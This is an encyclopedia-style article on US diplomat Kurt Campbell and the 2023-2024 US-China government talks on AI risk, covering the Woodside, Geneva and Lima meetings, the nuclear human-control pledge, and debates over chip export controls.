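# Kurt Campbell on US-China government talks about AI risk, 2023 to 2024

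## Campbell's role and the three US-China agreements on AI

Kurt Campbell, an American diplomat and Asia specialist, held two senior posts under President Joe Biden while the United States and China were opening their first official talks on the risks of artificial intelligence. From January 2021 he was coordinator for the Indo-Pacific at the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy. From February 2024 he was deputy secretary of state, the second-ranking post at the State Department. Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold the talks when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Officials of the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

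Campbell had worked on Asia, in and out of government, long before AI was on the agenda. Harry Walker Agency's speaker biography, *Kurt Campbell*, lists him as assistant secretary of state for East Asian and Pacific affairs from 2009 to 2013, then founding head of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, until 2021. He had earlier co-founded and run the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. He joined the Biden administration at its start, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *A Conversation With U.S. Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell* (2024). The Senate confirmed him as deputy secretary by 92 votes to 5 on 6 February 2024, and he took the oath on 12 February. According to the Associated Press' *US Senate confirms Asia hand Kurt Campbell as country's No 2 diplomat*, the choice reflected the importance of relations with China, at a time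 when the war in Gaza was drawing American attention back to the Middle East.

Campbell's statements about the AI talks carry weight because he worked near the centre of China policy throughout, first at the White House and then at the State Department. They also call for some care, because he was not a technology official, other people led the American side in Geneva, and the official record shows him present at only one of the three steps.

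Most of that record consists of readouts, the summaries that each government publishes separately after a meeting. Two readouts of the same conversation can differ considerably, so the most reliable evidence of what the two sides agreed is the wording that appears in both.

### Woodside, 15 November 2023

The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), the transcript of Biden's session with reporters that evening, lists AI third, after renewed cooperation against fentanyl trafficking and the return of direct contacts between the two militaries. Biden promised to "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" in order to work out "what's dangerous and what's acceptable". He presented all three agreements as part of what officials called managed competition, in which the United States would go on competing with China while keeping channels open so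 that rivalry did not turn into conflict.

The formal commitment is one sentence long. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the two leaders endorsed government talks as the way to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The commitment made the risks of the most capable systems the subject of the talks, but did not set a date or specify which agencies would attend.

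Beijing's text was more guarded. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among areas for more dialogue and cooperation, beside a working group on counternarcotics, without mentioning risk or safety. Elsewhere, the text presents AI as an opportunity. Xi grouped it with climate change as an emerging field in which the two countries had common interests, and the ministry reported that Biden was ready to strengthen cooperation on AI. Xi also complained about American export controls, which limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and described the stifling of China's technological progress as containment. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a short bulletin from the state news agency, reported only that the presidents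 had agreed to set up the talks.

*A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, called Xinhua's wording "more circumspect" than the American version and attributed the difficulty to the lack of a shared problem. In earlier US-China discussions, "AI" had meant everything from self-driving cars and autonomous weapons to ChatGPT. The American wording said the two sides had agreed to discuss the dangers of advanced systems, while the Chinese wording said only that they had agreed to discuss AI, which would allow a protest about chip controls as much as an exchange on safety testing.

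American officials were modest about the result. A senior administration official briefed reporters at the estate that afternoon, according to *Pool Reports of November 15, 2023* (Gangitano, 2023), the notes that one reporter takes on behalf of the whole press corps. The official described the AI channel as "basically early stages mechanisms" and said the subject was "not yet ready for a declaration". The White House gave the briefing on condition that the speaker remain unnamed. Campbell was one of several people senior enough to have given it, but the notes provide no basis for attributing the remarks to him.

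His presence at the main meeting is much better documented. The participant list that the White House gave Gangitano includes Campbell among the twelve officials on Biden's side of the table, along with Secretary of State Antony Blinken, the secretaries of the treasury and commerce, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Campbell did not attend the working lunch with Xi that followed, where only Blinken and Sullivan joined Biden. Neither government published a record of who besides the presidents spoke about AI, so what Campbell contributed to the main Woodside session, if anything, is unknown.

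### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The experts met six months later in Geneva. The White House announced a modest goal for the meeting, which was to exchange views on how each government understood the risks of advanced AI and what each was trying to do about them. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

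Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the Chinese side, whereas Washington had sent technology specialists to lead its delegation. Yang had sat opposite Campbell at Woodside, but the American list for that meeting includes neither Chhabra nor Center. The White House also listed Chinese participants from the science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator), the ministry for industry and information technology, and the Communist Party's own foreign affairs office. Neither government listed a defence ministry among the participants, although the presidents would address military uses of AI in Lima six months later.

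The two governments met behind closed doors and issued separate summaries the next day. The US government called the discussion "candid and constructive". The Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, which posted its summary on the social media platform WeChat, called it in-depth, professional and constructive. Both governments reported that each side had explained its approach to AI risk, and both linked the meeting to what Biden and Xi had agreed in California.

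Each government also used its summary to register a complaint. The White House reported that the American delegation had raised "concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that the American spokesperson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant. According to the Chinese summary, as translated by Geopolitechs (2024), a website that reproduced it in both languages, China took "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" on AI. The Chinese word translated as "pressure", *daya*, is harsher and closer to "suppression".

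The two sides also differed over who should write the rules. China wanted the United Nations to lead global AI governance, and said it was willing to work with other countries, including the United States, on a framework and standards that many states could accept. The American summary referred to building global consensus around "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems and did not mention the United Nations. Keaten and Chan pointed out that a leading role for the UN could sideline Washington.

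The day's talks produced no agreement or joint statement. Geopolitechs summed up the Chinese text as "Very limited consensus, no agreement or material outcome", and nothing in the American text contradicts this. The American text's only forward-looking line affirmed the need to keep communication open on AI risk and safety "as an important part of responsibly managing competition". Neither side announced a date for a second round.

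Neither government's account of the Geneva meeting mentions Campbell. He had been deputy secretary for three months by then, and one of the two American leads, Center, came from his department. The published accounts include Center's title but not who oversaw Center's office or who approved the delegation's instructions. Campbell may well have helped with the preparations, as a deputy secretary with his background in Asia plausibly would, but the accounts do not show that he did.

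### Lima, 16 November 2024

The last step came eleven days after the election that returned Donald Trump to office, when Biden and Xi met on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies in Peru. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...". On military AI more generally, they stressed the need to "consider carefully the potential risks" and to "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner".

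The first of those sentences concerns nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars pick up signs of a launch, analysts judge whether the signs are real, and advisers put options to the national leader, whose order then goes to the crews who hold the weapons. AI could be used at any of these steps, and its appeal is obvious in the early ones, which require finding faint patterns quickly in large amounts of data.

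Governments worry about error under time pressure. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, which leaves a leader minutes to decide how to respond. If an AI system wrongly reports an attack with great confidence, the people receiving the warning may have no time to work out why, and may defer to it. If an AI system could also order a launch, no person would be in a position to question the warning first. Rivals also can't easily see how much the other has automated, so each may speed up its own systems based on a guess. The Brookings commentary had proposed a shared understanding that only humans make launch decisions as one of the "tangible early wins" the new dialogue could achieve.

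Sullivan explained the agreement to reporters that day in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, but he was concerned about "a long-term strategic risk" that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI could fail to reach an understanding on anything in either field. He described the statement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. China had never made the statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

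China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of the Lima meeting, and they differ on AI. The main readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the nuclear sentence in nearly the same words as the American readout. It leaves out the companion sentence on military AI and mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good for all", not the risks of AI. About three and a half hours later, by the ministry's time stamps, its spokesperson published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). In it, the presidents affirm the need to deal with the risks of AI systems and to "make AI safer", and they call for "a prudent and responsible attitude" in developing AI for military use.

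The first Chinese text shows Beijing accepting only the nuclear line. The second nearly matches the US account on AI and includes the language on risk and safety that Beijing had left out of its Woodside readout a year earlier. This was a real change, although the ministry put that language in a supplement rather than in the main record of what Xi had agreed.

The commitment on nuclear weapons does not itself mention AI in the American text or either of the ministry's English ones, so readers have to infer the connection from the surrounding words. Chinese state media made the link clearer. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) reports that the presidents called for human control "instead of AI". In the Chinese-language version that Han and Yang reported for the same agency, the nuclear commitment is the final clause of a long sentence about AI governance.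 Both governments therefore almost certainly meant the line to be about AI, though neither specified what human control would require in practice.

Whether Campbell attended is less certain for Lima than for Woodside, because the White House readout of Lima doesn't list participants. The Reuters captions in StratNews Global's *In Photos* (2024) identify Blinken, Sullivan and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China, on the American side of the table. *Pool Reports of November 14, 2024* (Kane and Kemp, 2024) reproduces the passenger list for Biden's flight to Peru, which does not include Campbell. The list is weak evidence that he was absent, since Blinken was not on it either and reached Lima separately. The U.S. Department of State's *Public Schedule* (2024) for 18 November, two days after the meeting, is stronger evidence. It has Campbell giving a speech in Washington at eleven in the morning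 while Blinken was still travelling in South America with the president. Campbell could have flown to Lima and back in time, but he more likely stayed in Washington. Neither government's account gives him any part in the Lima wording.

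## What Campbell said the talks could achieve

Campbell made his clearest public statement about the AI talks on 24 June 2024, six weeks after the Geneva meeting, in two sentences of an answer to a question about military contacts with China. He presented the talks as one of several narrow dialogues that might reduce the risk of unintended war, and he thought the two sides were most likely to find common ground on the danger that AI poses to the control of nuclear weapons. He did not predict that the talks would succeed. In interviews, speeches and testimony before and after that date, he treated AI mainly as a field in which the United States had to stay ahead of China.

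### Before Geneva

ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider interviewed Campbell in about September 2023, before the Woodside summit, for the podcast episode *Kurt Campbell on Grand Strategy*. Schneider asked what engagement with Beijing could realistically achieve over the next eighteen months. Campbell hoped for "some careful arenas" in which the two countries could work together, and gave fentanyl and parts of climate policy as examples. He also wanted educational exchanges to continue and both governments to follow a general practice of "no surprises". He said competition would remain "the dominant theme" of the relationship.

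Campbell was wary of the United States looking too eager for talks. In his experience, Chinese officials behaved as though Washington always had to make the next move and wanted diplomacy more than they did. He said the United States was eager to set up military channels because it took the responsibilities of a global power more seriously. But allies became nervous when Washington seemed too enthusiastic, because they feared it would make concessions. China appeared willing to talk for the time being, and Campbell said nobody could tell how long that would last. Schneider asked whether the United States still wanted the largest possible lead in AI. Campbell answered that the policy was to keep investing and, where possible, to keep a competitive edge.

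That wariness may be one reason he said so little about the AI talks after Biden and Xi agreed to them at Woodside. Three weeks later, on 7 December 2023, he appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as the nominee for deputy secretary of state. *Opening Statement of Dr. Kurt Campbell* (Campbell, 2023) lists "the evolution of emerging technologies" among the challenges facing American diplomacy, but mentions neither AI nor the talks. He promised to build on the administration's successful initiatives, and every one he named was a partnership with allies or friendly countries, such as the AUKUS submarine agreement with Australia and Britain. When he told the senators that "direct dialogue is essential", he was talking about America's partners, not Beijing. A nominee's opening statement is short and written to win votes, so the omission is only weak evidence of what he thought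 of the talks.

Campbell gave more informative answers at the China Town Hall on 9 April 2024, five weeks before the Geneva meeting, because an audience member asked him directly where the two countries should work together. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2024), a non-profit that promotes contact between the two countries, broadcasts the event every year. That evening it reached more than 70 venues in the United States, Canada and China.

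Campbell first outlined Biden's China policy. The first part was investment in the technologies that determine national strength. These included AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, synthetic biology and robotics, which he called "the high ground for national power and strategic competition". The second part was work with allies. He then turned to engagement with China itself, which aimed to keep competition "from veering into confrontation or conflict". Open lines of communication would let the two governments reach each other after a misunderstanding or an accident. He said those lines were now "almost fully open", with the main gap on the military side. He mentioned a recent call with China's "executive vice minister", but did not say what they had discussed.

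Later in the broadcast Gabriela Preziosi, at Tulane University's venue, asked which areas the United States should seek engagement in and how he would rank them. The organisers had polled the audience on the same question and let people choose more than one answer:

| Area for cooperation | Share of audience choosing it |
|---|---|
| People-to-people contacts | 34% |
| Climate | 28% |
| Trade and investment | 27% |
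| International conflict resolution | 22% |
| Technology | 19% |
| Illicit drugs | 3% |

Campbell put climate first, calling it an "existential issue" and the fundamental responsibility of both countries. He then named people-to-people contacts and education. His last examples were North Korea and Burma, on which American and Chinese officials had worked quietly when he was assistant secretary of state. In such cases, he said, the two governments might "not necessarily cooperate, but align". He did not name AI, although almost a fifth of the audience had picked technology. The date of the Geneva meeting may still have been confidential, but Campbell could have mentioned the talks, which Biden and Xi had announced five months earlier.

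Campbell could rank a topic high without expecting much from it. On climate, he complained that China was still financing coal plants at home and that Americans tended to be grateful when Chinese officials merely turned up at international meetings. He said that despite their trade, the two countries had never built the "habits of cooperation" they would need. Talks on AI could have been one way to build those habits, but he did not connect the two.

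### The question from the Joint Staff

The June remarks come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), an uncorrected transcript of a morning of speeches and panels. The council, a membership organisation and research institute, was launching a programme on China under Rush Doshi, who had worked with Campbell at the White House. About 300 people attended in person and several hundred more watched online. The audience included reporters and current and former officials, and everything was on the record.

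Campbell's keynote was about whether the United States could keep its attention on Asia while wars continued in Ukraine and Gaza. He offered the Woodside summit as evidence that it could. He said Biden's day with Xi had "unlocked cooperation on counternarcotics, restoration of military ties" and an effort to stabilise relations. He didn't mention the AI talks, which Biden had announced alongside the counternarcotics cooperation and military ties, even though American and Chinese officials had by then met in Geneva.

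AI talks came up only afterwards, when a woman from the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior American military officers, asked about renewed contacts between the two armed forces and what the administration had learned from forty years of starting and stopping them. Campbell replied that the administration now wanted a few high-level meetings, reliable lines of communication, and mechanisms for dealing with "inadvertence and miscalculation", which he considered the biggest near-term risk.

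Campbell gave the example of the 2001 EP-3 crisis, in which an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Campbell said the two governments could once treat such a collision almost as an isolated event, but both now had more forces deployed forward and on higher alert, so a similar accident could easily escalate.

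He then turned from accidents to doctrine, or how each side thinks about using its forces. He said Washington had sought a dialogue on nuclear matters for years. China had been reluctant to discuss anything implying that it was "prepared to limit a dramatic increase in their nuclear arsenal", but it might be willing to talk about other nuclear issues. He then devoted two sentences to AI. "We have had an initial discussion on AI," he said, and he thought both nations understood "on some level" the challenges it presents to military command and control, "particularly in the nuclear arena".

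Campbell wanted "careful, very well-focused dialogs". He added that the administration shared its objectives and the results with key members of Congress and partner governments. This was probably meant to reassure critics such as Senator James Risch, who had argued at Campbell's confirmation hearing that Beijing would use working groups to constrain American policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Senator peppers US State Department nominee Kurt Campbell with questions about China*.

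Campbell called such efforts prudent but said he was "not sure whether in a crisis they will be decisive". He was thinking of crisis channels the two countries had set up before, where no one answered when the Americans called. He thought a mechanism was worth having only if it had "institutional viability" and was more than public diplomacy.

The Washington Times (2024) reported these remarks the same day. Its quotations match the transcript apart from small slips, but after quoting Campbell on the other nuclear issues that China might discuss, the reporter added that AI was one of them and attributed this to him. This reading is natural, because Campbell's sentence about AI comes immediately afterwards. However, he said that the two governments had already had a first discussion of AI and that both saw a danger in it, not that China was ready to negotiate about AI in its nuclear forces.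 The article also leaves out his doubt that the dialogues would prove decisive in a crisis.

### What White House officials said the same morning

Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation in Geneva, spoke later at the same event with Maher Bitar, the National Security Council's coordinator for intelligence and defence policy. The moderator, Ellen Nakashima of the *Washington Post*, told them Campbell had suggested that China had particular concerns about AI and nuclear command and control, although Campbell had attributed the concern to both countries. She then asked whether the subject had come up in Geneva and whether the two sides had agreed to focus on it.

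Chhabra answered by restating the American policy that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch a nuclear weapon". When Nakashima asked whether China agreed, he said, "Not agreed by China to date." He did not say whether China had refused or simply not answered, or where this had happened, though The Washington Times described it as a rejection that Beijing had delivered during the Geneva talks. He later declined to discuss private diplomatic exchanges. Xi did accept the principle in Lima that November. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from the research institute that Campbell co-founded, described the lead-up as "a year of grinding diplomacy".

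Chhabra described the talks more broadly than Campbell did. As AI systems became more powerful, he said, the two governments should have a place to exchange views on risk and safety, and a channel to use if needed. They would not bargain there over American technology controls. He called the Geneva meeting "an opening bid" in a conversation about what the leading risks were, and said that unofficial discussions between American and Chinese experts had so far found little overlap. Chinese officials sometimes told the Americans that the West was in a position to worry about safety while China concentrated on putting AI to use.

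These views are Chhabra's and should not be attributed to Campbell, but they make Campbell's emphasis easier to see. The American version of the Woodside commitment covered advanced AI in general, but Campbell did not mention safety testing, criminal misuse or the capabilities of the newest models. He was interested in how AI could complicate a military confrontation, which is unsurprising given that he had spent much of his career on Asian security.

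The two men also differed in how much common understanding they saw. Campbell thought both countries recognised the danger to nuclear command and control "on some level". Chhabra, who had attended the Geneva talks, said the two countries had yet to agree on the main risks. These statements are compatible if Campbell's qualifier is taken seriously, since Chinese officials could understand the danger and still be unwilling to sign an American rule about it.

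### The case for a narrow dialogue

In April and June, Campbell gave most of the steps in his argument for the AI talks, but he never presented the argument as a whole.

Campbell assumed the rivalry would continue. At the China Town Hall, a student at Northwestern University asked whether he believed Xi's assurance that China was not trying to outcompete the United States. Campbell replied that "China's competing to win, without question", and that fierce competition was not a bad thing if it was fair and stayed short of conflict. Talks on AI were therefore not meant to end the competition over it, so he could favour them and still support export controls.

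If neither government wants a war, the main danger in the short term is that one of them misreads the other. A working channel lets each side ask what happened before it reacts. Campbell wanted military operators as well as senior officials to have such contacts, because a confrontation between ships or aircraft begins with their crews.

Nuclear weapons make a misreading far more dangerous, and the usual remedy would be an agreement to limit them. Campbell considered this out of reach because China was building up its arsenal and did not want to discuss a ceiling. It was more practical to look for nuclear subjects that did not involve numbers, and AI in command and control was a good candidate. A country that promises to have humans decide on any launch can still build as many warheads as it likes and need not reveal how many it has. Campbell did not say this explicitly, but it is the most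 plausible reason for expecting a government that refuses arms limits to accept a rule about AI.

The promise would also serve both countries' interests, since each is safer if the other's warning systems work properly. On most other technology issues between them, an advantage for one is usually a loss for the other.

Near the end of the June session, a former CIA official asked Campbell about Chinese students at American universities. Campbell said he supported such exchanges but would like more Chinese students in the humanities and social sciences, "not particle physics", and he wanted the United States to recruit many more Indian students for technical fields. He also thought it possible to limit Chinese students' access to sensitive laboratory work. With joint research in AI and other advanced technology largely excluded, the two governments were left to discuss how to avoid AI's dangers.

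The argument is weakest where it assumes that a shared fear will lead to an agreement. The same fear could just as easily push both governments to automate faster. Campbell hedged his claim that the Chinese shared the American concern with "I think" and "on some level", and he gave no example of a Chinese official expressing it. He may have had private grounds for his view, but Chhabra's remarks an hour or two later gave the audience some reason to doubt it.

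Talks like those in Geneva could do little for a ship's captain in the first minutes after a collision, but in peacetime they could give each side a better idea of where the other used AI and where it would refuse to. Campbell brought up AI while discussing doctrine, not emergency communications, which suggests that he understood this. But he then spoke of "these mechanisms" as a group, so it is unclear whether his doubt about their value in a crisis covered the AI talks or only the hotlines.

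### July and October 2024

Campbell returned to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 30 July 2024 for a hearing on competition with China outside Asia. The printed record, the committee's *Strategic Competition with the PRC* (2025), contains two hours of testimony and his written answers to senators' later questions. He did not mention the AI talks in either, and no senator asked about them.

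Senator Tim Kaine asked what had become of China's promises at Woodside on fentanyl. "I was at Woodside, I was involved in this diplomacy closely," Campbell said, and the best grade he could give was "an incomplete". He said China had brought some prosecutions and closed a few of the companies involved, but had not done enough. He said much more about the fentanyl agreement than he ever said in public about the one on AI.

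AI came up several times at the hearing, always as a matter of competition. Campbell told senators that the United States led the field and should make Gulf states choose between American technology and close ties with China. Senator Brian Schatz raised China's export of facial recognition systems to governments that use them for repression. Campbell told the committee's chairman, Benjamin Cardin, in a written answer that the State Department and American companies had together committed $100 million to help developing countries use AI. In another written answer, he described China as seeking "to capture the swiftly developing frontier of artificial intelligence".

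An exchange with Risch bears more directly on the June argument. Risch complained that China had once again rejected arms control talks, and asked how the administration was strengthening deterrence in response. Most of the written reply concerns consultations with South Korea, Japan and Australia, but it ends by promising to keep up diplomatic pressure on China to take "practical measures to reduce strategic risks". Campbell had described the same approach a month earlier, with risk reduction in place of limits on weapons. A rule on AI in nuclear command would have been an obvious example of a practical measure, but the reply gives no example. It also relies on pressure, whereas Campbell had spoken of a shared understanding. Department staff usually draft such replies, so the wording is better evidence of official policy than of his own thinking. Campbell had suggested that Beijing might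 discuss other nuclear issues, but its refusal to hold arms control talks made that look less likely, at least for that summer.

On 2 October he discussed the administration's foreign policy with Aaron David Miller in an online event at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Carnegie's summary, published with the recording, mentions the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, supplies of critical minerals, climate change and emerging technology. It does not mention talks with China on AI, but it is only a few lines long and may omit much of what they discussed.

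## Objections from Congress and from Beijing

The AI risk talks had critics in both Washington and Beijing. Senator James Risch of Idaho, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, believed China would use new dialogues to restrain the United States, while Chinese officials suspected the United States would use them to restrain China. Campbell appeared before Risch at two hearings and left much of the senator's case unanswered. He is not known to have publicly answered what the Chinese delegation said in Geneva, but between 2023 and 2026 he repeatedly defended the chip restrictions it had complained about.

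### Risch's case against working groups

At Campbell's confirmation hearing in December 2023, Risch objected that Beijing wanted to "tie us up in these mechanisms" and use them to constrain American policy (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Ranking Member Risch Opening Statement at Nomination Hearing for Deputy Secretary*). He meant the working groups that the two governments were reviving. He did not mention AI, but his reasoning applies just as well to the AI talks.

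He gave that reasoning in only a few sentences, but the rest is easy to infer. American officials who have put effort into a channel want to keep it. Any new sanction or chip rule could lead Beijing to suspend the channel, so some officials will delay or weaken the measure. Beijing risks little, since it has offered only to attend meetings and can suspend them without breaking a promise.

Risch's concern had a recent precedent. In August 2022, China largely halted military dialogue, a safety channel, to punish Washington for House speaker Nancy Pelosi's trip to Taiwan, as the South China Morning Post noted in its report on the hearing. Risch added that talks could prevent miscalculation only if the other side acted in good faith. Within days of agreeing to resume talks, he said, China had endangered American and allied sailors with aggressive acts at sea and in the air.

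Campbell did not respond directly to the criticism of military dialogue, according to the same report. He said more about Ukraine, where he had moved towards Risch's view. He said a meeting with the senator's staff had given him "a greater sense of what the limitations are" on any Chinese role in making peace. The committee had not yet voted, so his silence about the working groups doesn't mean he agreed with the criticism.

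Campbell shared some of Risch's worry. In the ChinaTalk interview a few months earlier, Schneider reminded him that he had warned against the United States becoming a "wildly ardent suitor" of Beijing. But Campbell's answer was to hold a few careful talks, whereas Risch doubted that such talks were worth having.

Two weeks after the hearing, General Charles Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke by video with his Chinese counterpart, General Liu Zhenli. It was the first conversation between the two countries' military leaders in more than a year, according to Axios' *U.S. and China military leaders speak for the first time* (2023). The call showed that Beijing would keep at least the formal part of its Woodside promise. It gave little indication of how Chinese ships and aircraft would behave afterwards, which was Risch's main concern.

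### The cancelled arms control talks

At the hearing on 30 July 2024, Risch reminded Campbell of his own prediction that China would agree to new dialogues "to placate us" and later use them against the United States. "They just did that by canceling arms control talks yet again," he said, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations record. China's foreign ministry had announced about two weeks earlier that it was suspending the talks, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

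Risch was just as angry about the American response. The administration had published the size of the US nuclear stockpile, but China had not published its own in return. He said the disclosure had merely saved China the expense of spying, and called it "pandering".

Campbell did not address either point in his testimony. Risch did not press him, and used his question time for Ukraine, Iranian oil, Europe and India. The later written answers defended publishing the stockpile figures as "not a concession but a demonstration of leadership". They acknowledged that neither China nor Russia had matched it, and said Washington was encouraging other countries to press both to do so. The answer on the cancelled talks promised more pressure on China but did not address Risch's claim that his prediction had come true.

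Campbell came closest to a general reply in a written answer about climate policy. Risch had asked why the State Department would help China deal with American states and cities when China used such contacts to gain influence. Campbell accepted that China tried to co-opt local officials and said the department was briefing them on the risk. He then argued that the world could not meet its climate goals unless China, the largest emitter, cut its emissions faster. He could have defended the AI talks in the same way, since the United States cannot reduce the risk of a nuclear accident between the two countries by itself, but he did not extend the argument to AI in his written answers.

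The cancellation supports only part of Risch's case. It shows that Beijing would suspend a security dialogue over a separate dispute, so Washington could not rely on such talks to last. But Risch's larger claim was that dialogues would constrain American policy, and if the arms sales were the real reason for the cancellation, the talks had not stopped the United States from selling arms to Taiwan. The cancellation also did not end all discussion of nuclear weapons, since Xi agreed to the Lima statement less than four months later.

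Distrust of Beijing was bipartisan. When the Trump administration considered a new AI channel in May 2026, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner". He thought such talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

### Beijing's objection and the Geneva accounts

China's government objected to the idea of managed competition. After the Woodside summit, its foreign ministry said, "Major-country competition cannot solve the problems facing China and the United States," as quoted by VOA, the US-funded broadcaster. Chinese officials also objected to export controls, and thought that a government keeping advanced chips from China was in no position to ask for its cooperation on the dangers of AI.

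This objection is stronger than a complaint about lost trade. American companies lead in AI, and several are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. If the most advanced systems are the dangerous ones, the country building them could reasonably show restraint first. Instead, Washington was trying to preserve its lead by restricting China's access to hardware while inviting China to discuss limits. Beijing could easily see this as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

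The only sign of this argument in the official summaries of the Geneva meeting was China's "stern stance" on American restrictions. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gave a fuller account, drawn from four people who had attended. They said the Americans had arrived with high hopes, although the White House had announced only modest aims. The Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about AI systems escaping human control as academic and almost theoretical, and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

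The four spoke anonymously, long after the meeting, while Washington was debating whether to reopen the talks. But their account fits China's summary and Chhabra's remarks of June 2024. It is probably right about the general course of the meeting, though it may overstate how high hopes were.

Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also offered a simpler explanation, that they were not as "AGI-pilled" as the Americans. They were less convinced that AGI would transform everything, so losing control of it seemed an abstract danger, not very relevant to how China was using AI. Sullivan believed Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, accepted the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency about it.

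Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that China was so uninterested. Chinese technologists followed American AI closely, he said, and leaders of China's top laboratories had openly complained of a shortage of computing power. He thought China was behind because it could not keep up, not because it had chosen a different goal. The Los Angeles Times article also described a pattern in earlier negotiations, such as those over China's entry to the World Trade Organization, in which Beijing had claimed to be behind and won concessions.

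The effect of easing the chip rules would have depended on which of these explanations is right. If Chinese officials didn't believe in runaway AI, easing the rules would not have made them want to discuss it. If they feared a trap, the rules were their best evidence of one. If they were bargaining, they wanted relief from the rules in return. The delegation came from several ministries and the Communist Party, so its members may have had different motives.

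Later Chinese writing gives some support to Sullivan's simpler explanation. aisafetychina's newsletter *China, US Launch AI Dialogue* (2026) summarised an article warning that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems. The article cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic whose ability to break into computer systems had alarmed both governments. At least some Chinese experts took the danger more seriously once they had an actual system to worry about.

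### Restricting chips while discussing risk

Risch doubted that talks could be kept separate from the wider competition and thought they would weaken American policy. The Chinese government shared his doubt but objected that American policy undermined the talks. Campbell believed the United States could hold talks while competing with China, as long as its export controls were narrow and American officials explained them.

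At the China Town Hall in April 2024, Stephen Orlins, president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, told Campbell that Xi Jinping had recently complained to visiting Americans about the "over-securitization" of the relationship. Orlins mentioned cranes, chips, electric vehicles and batteries as goods that now counted as national security matters. Campbell answered that the administration's approach was "high fences and small yards", meaning strict controls on a short list of technologies. He said the aim was to restrict dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, where it could harm American security. He added that American officials had been clear about this with their Chinese counterparts, and he considered those conversations helpful.

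In the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider asked Campbell whether he would be more afraid of controls that were too tight or too loose. Campbell disliked the choice but said he would "probably be more worried about too loose". He wanted to keep certain American technologies from strengthening China's military and security services, but he was less sure that this would work and spoke of "active debates" about how effective such limits could be. He said the United States ultimately had to rely on "running faster", by which he meant investing more at home and working with allies.

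Campbell's distinction is hard to apply to AI chips, because the same chip can help train a military system or a translation program. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a former Biden official said the administration had expected AI to improve rapidly as developers used more computing power. If so, a country with fewer advanced chips will be slower at nearly everything it does with AI, and the restrictions will have broad effects even if they cover few products. Campbell counted AI among the foundations of national power, so Chinese listeners had some reason to doubt that Washington was worried only about weapons.

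He returned to the subject in May 2026, shortly before President Trump met Xi in Beijing. By then he was back at The Asia Group as chairman, and he spoke on the firm's podcast, in the episode The Asia Group's *Single Combat*. He said the Biden administration had believed the United States had "a few areas of narrow advantage", namely AI chips better than any China could make and certain kinds of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Trump and his advisers had rejected the policy of restricting China's access to them. They had made it much easier for China to buy some advanced chips and were discussing whether to let it import more chipmaking equipment.

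Campbell attributed the reasoning to David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who argued that sales would addict China to American technology and keep it from developing alternatives. Campbell called this "a profound misreading of where President Xi wants to take China". In every strategic text of Xi's that Campbell had seen, Xi wanted China to depend less on foreign chips. Campbell added that both parties had supported most of the earlier restrictions, and that Republicans in Congress were probably worried in private about what Trump might concede.

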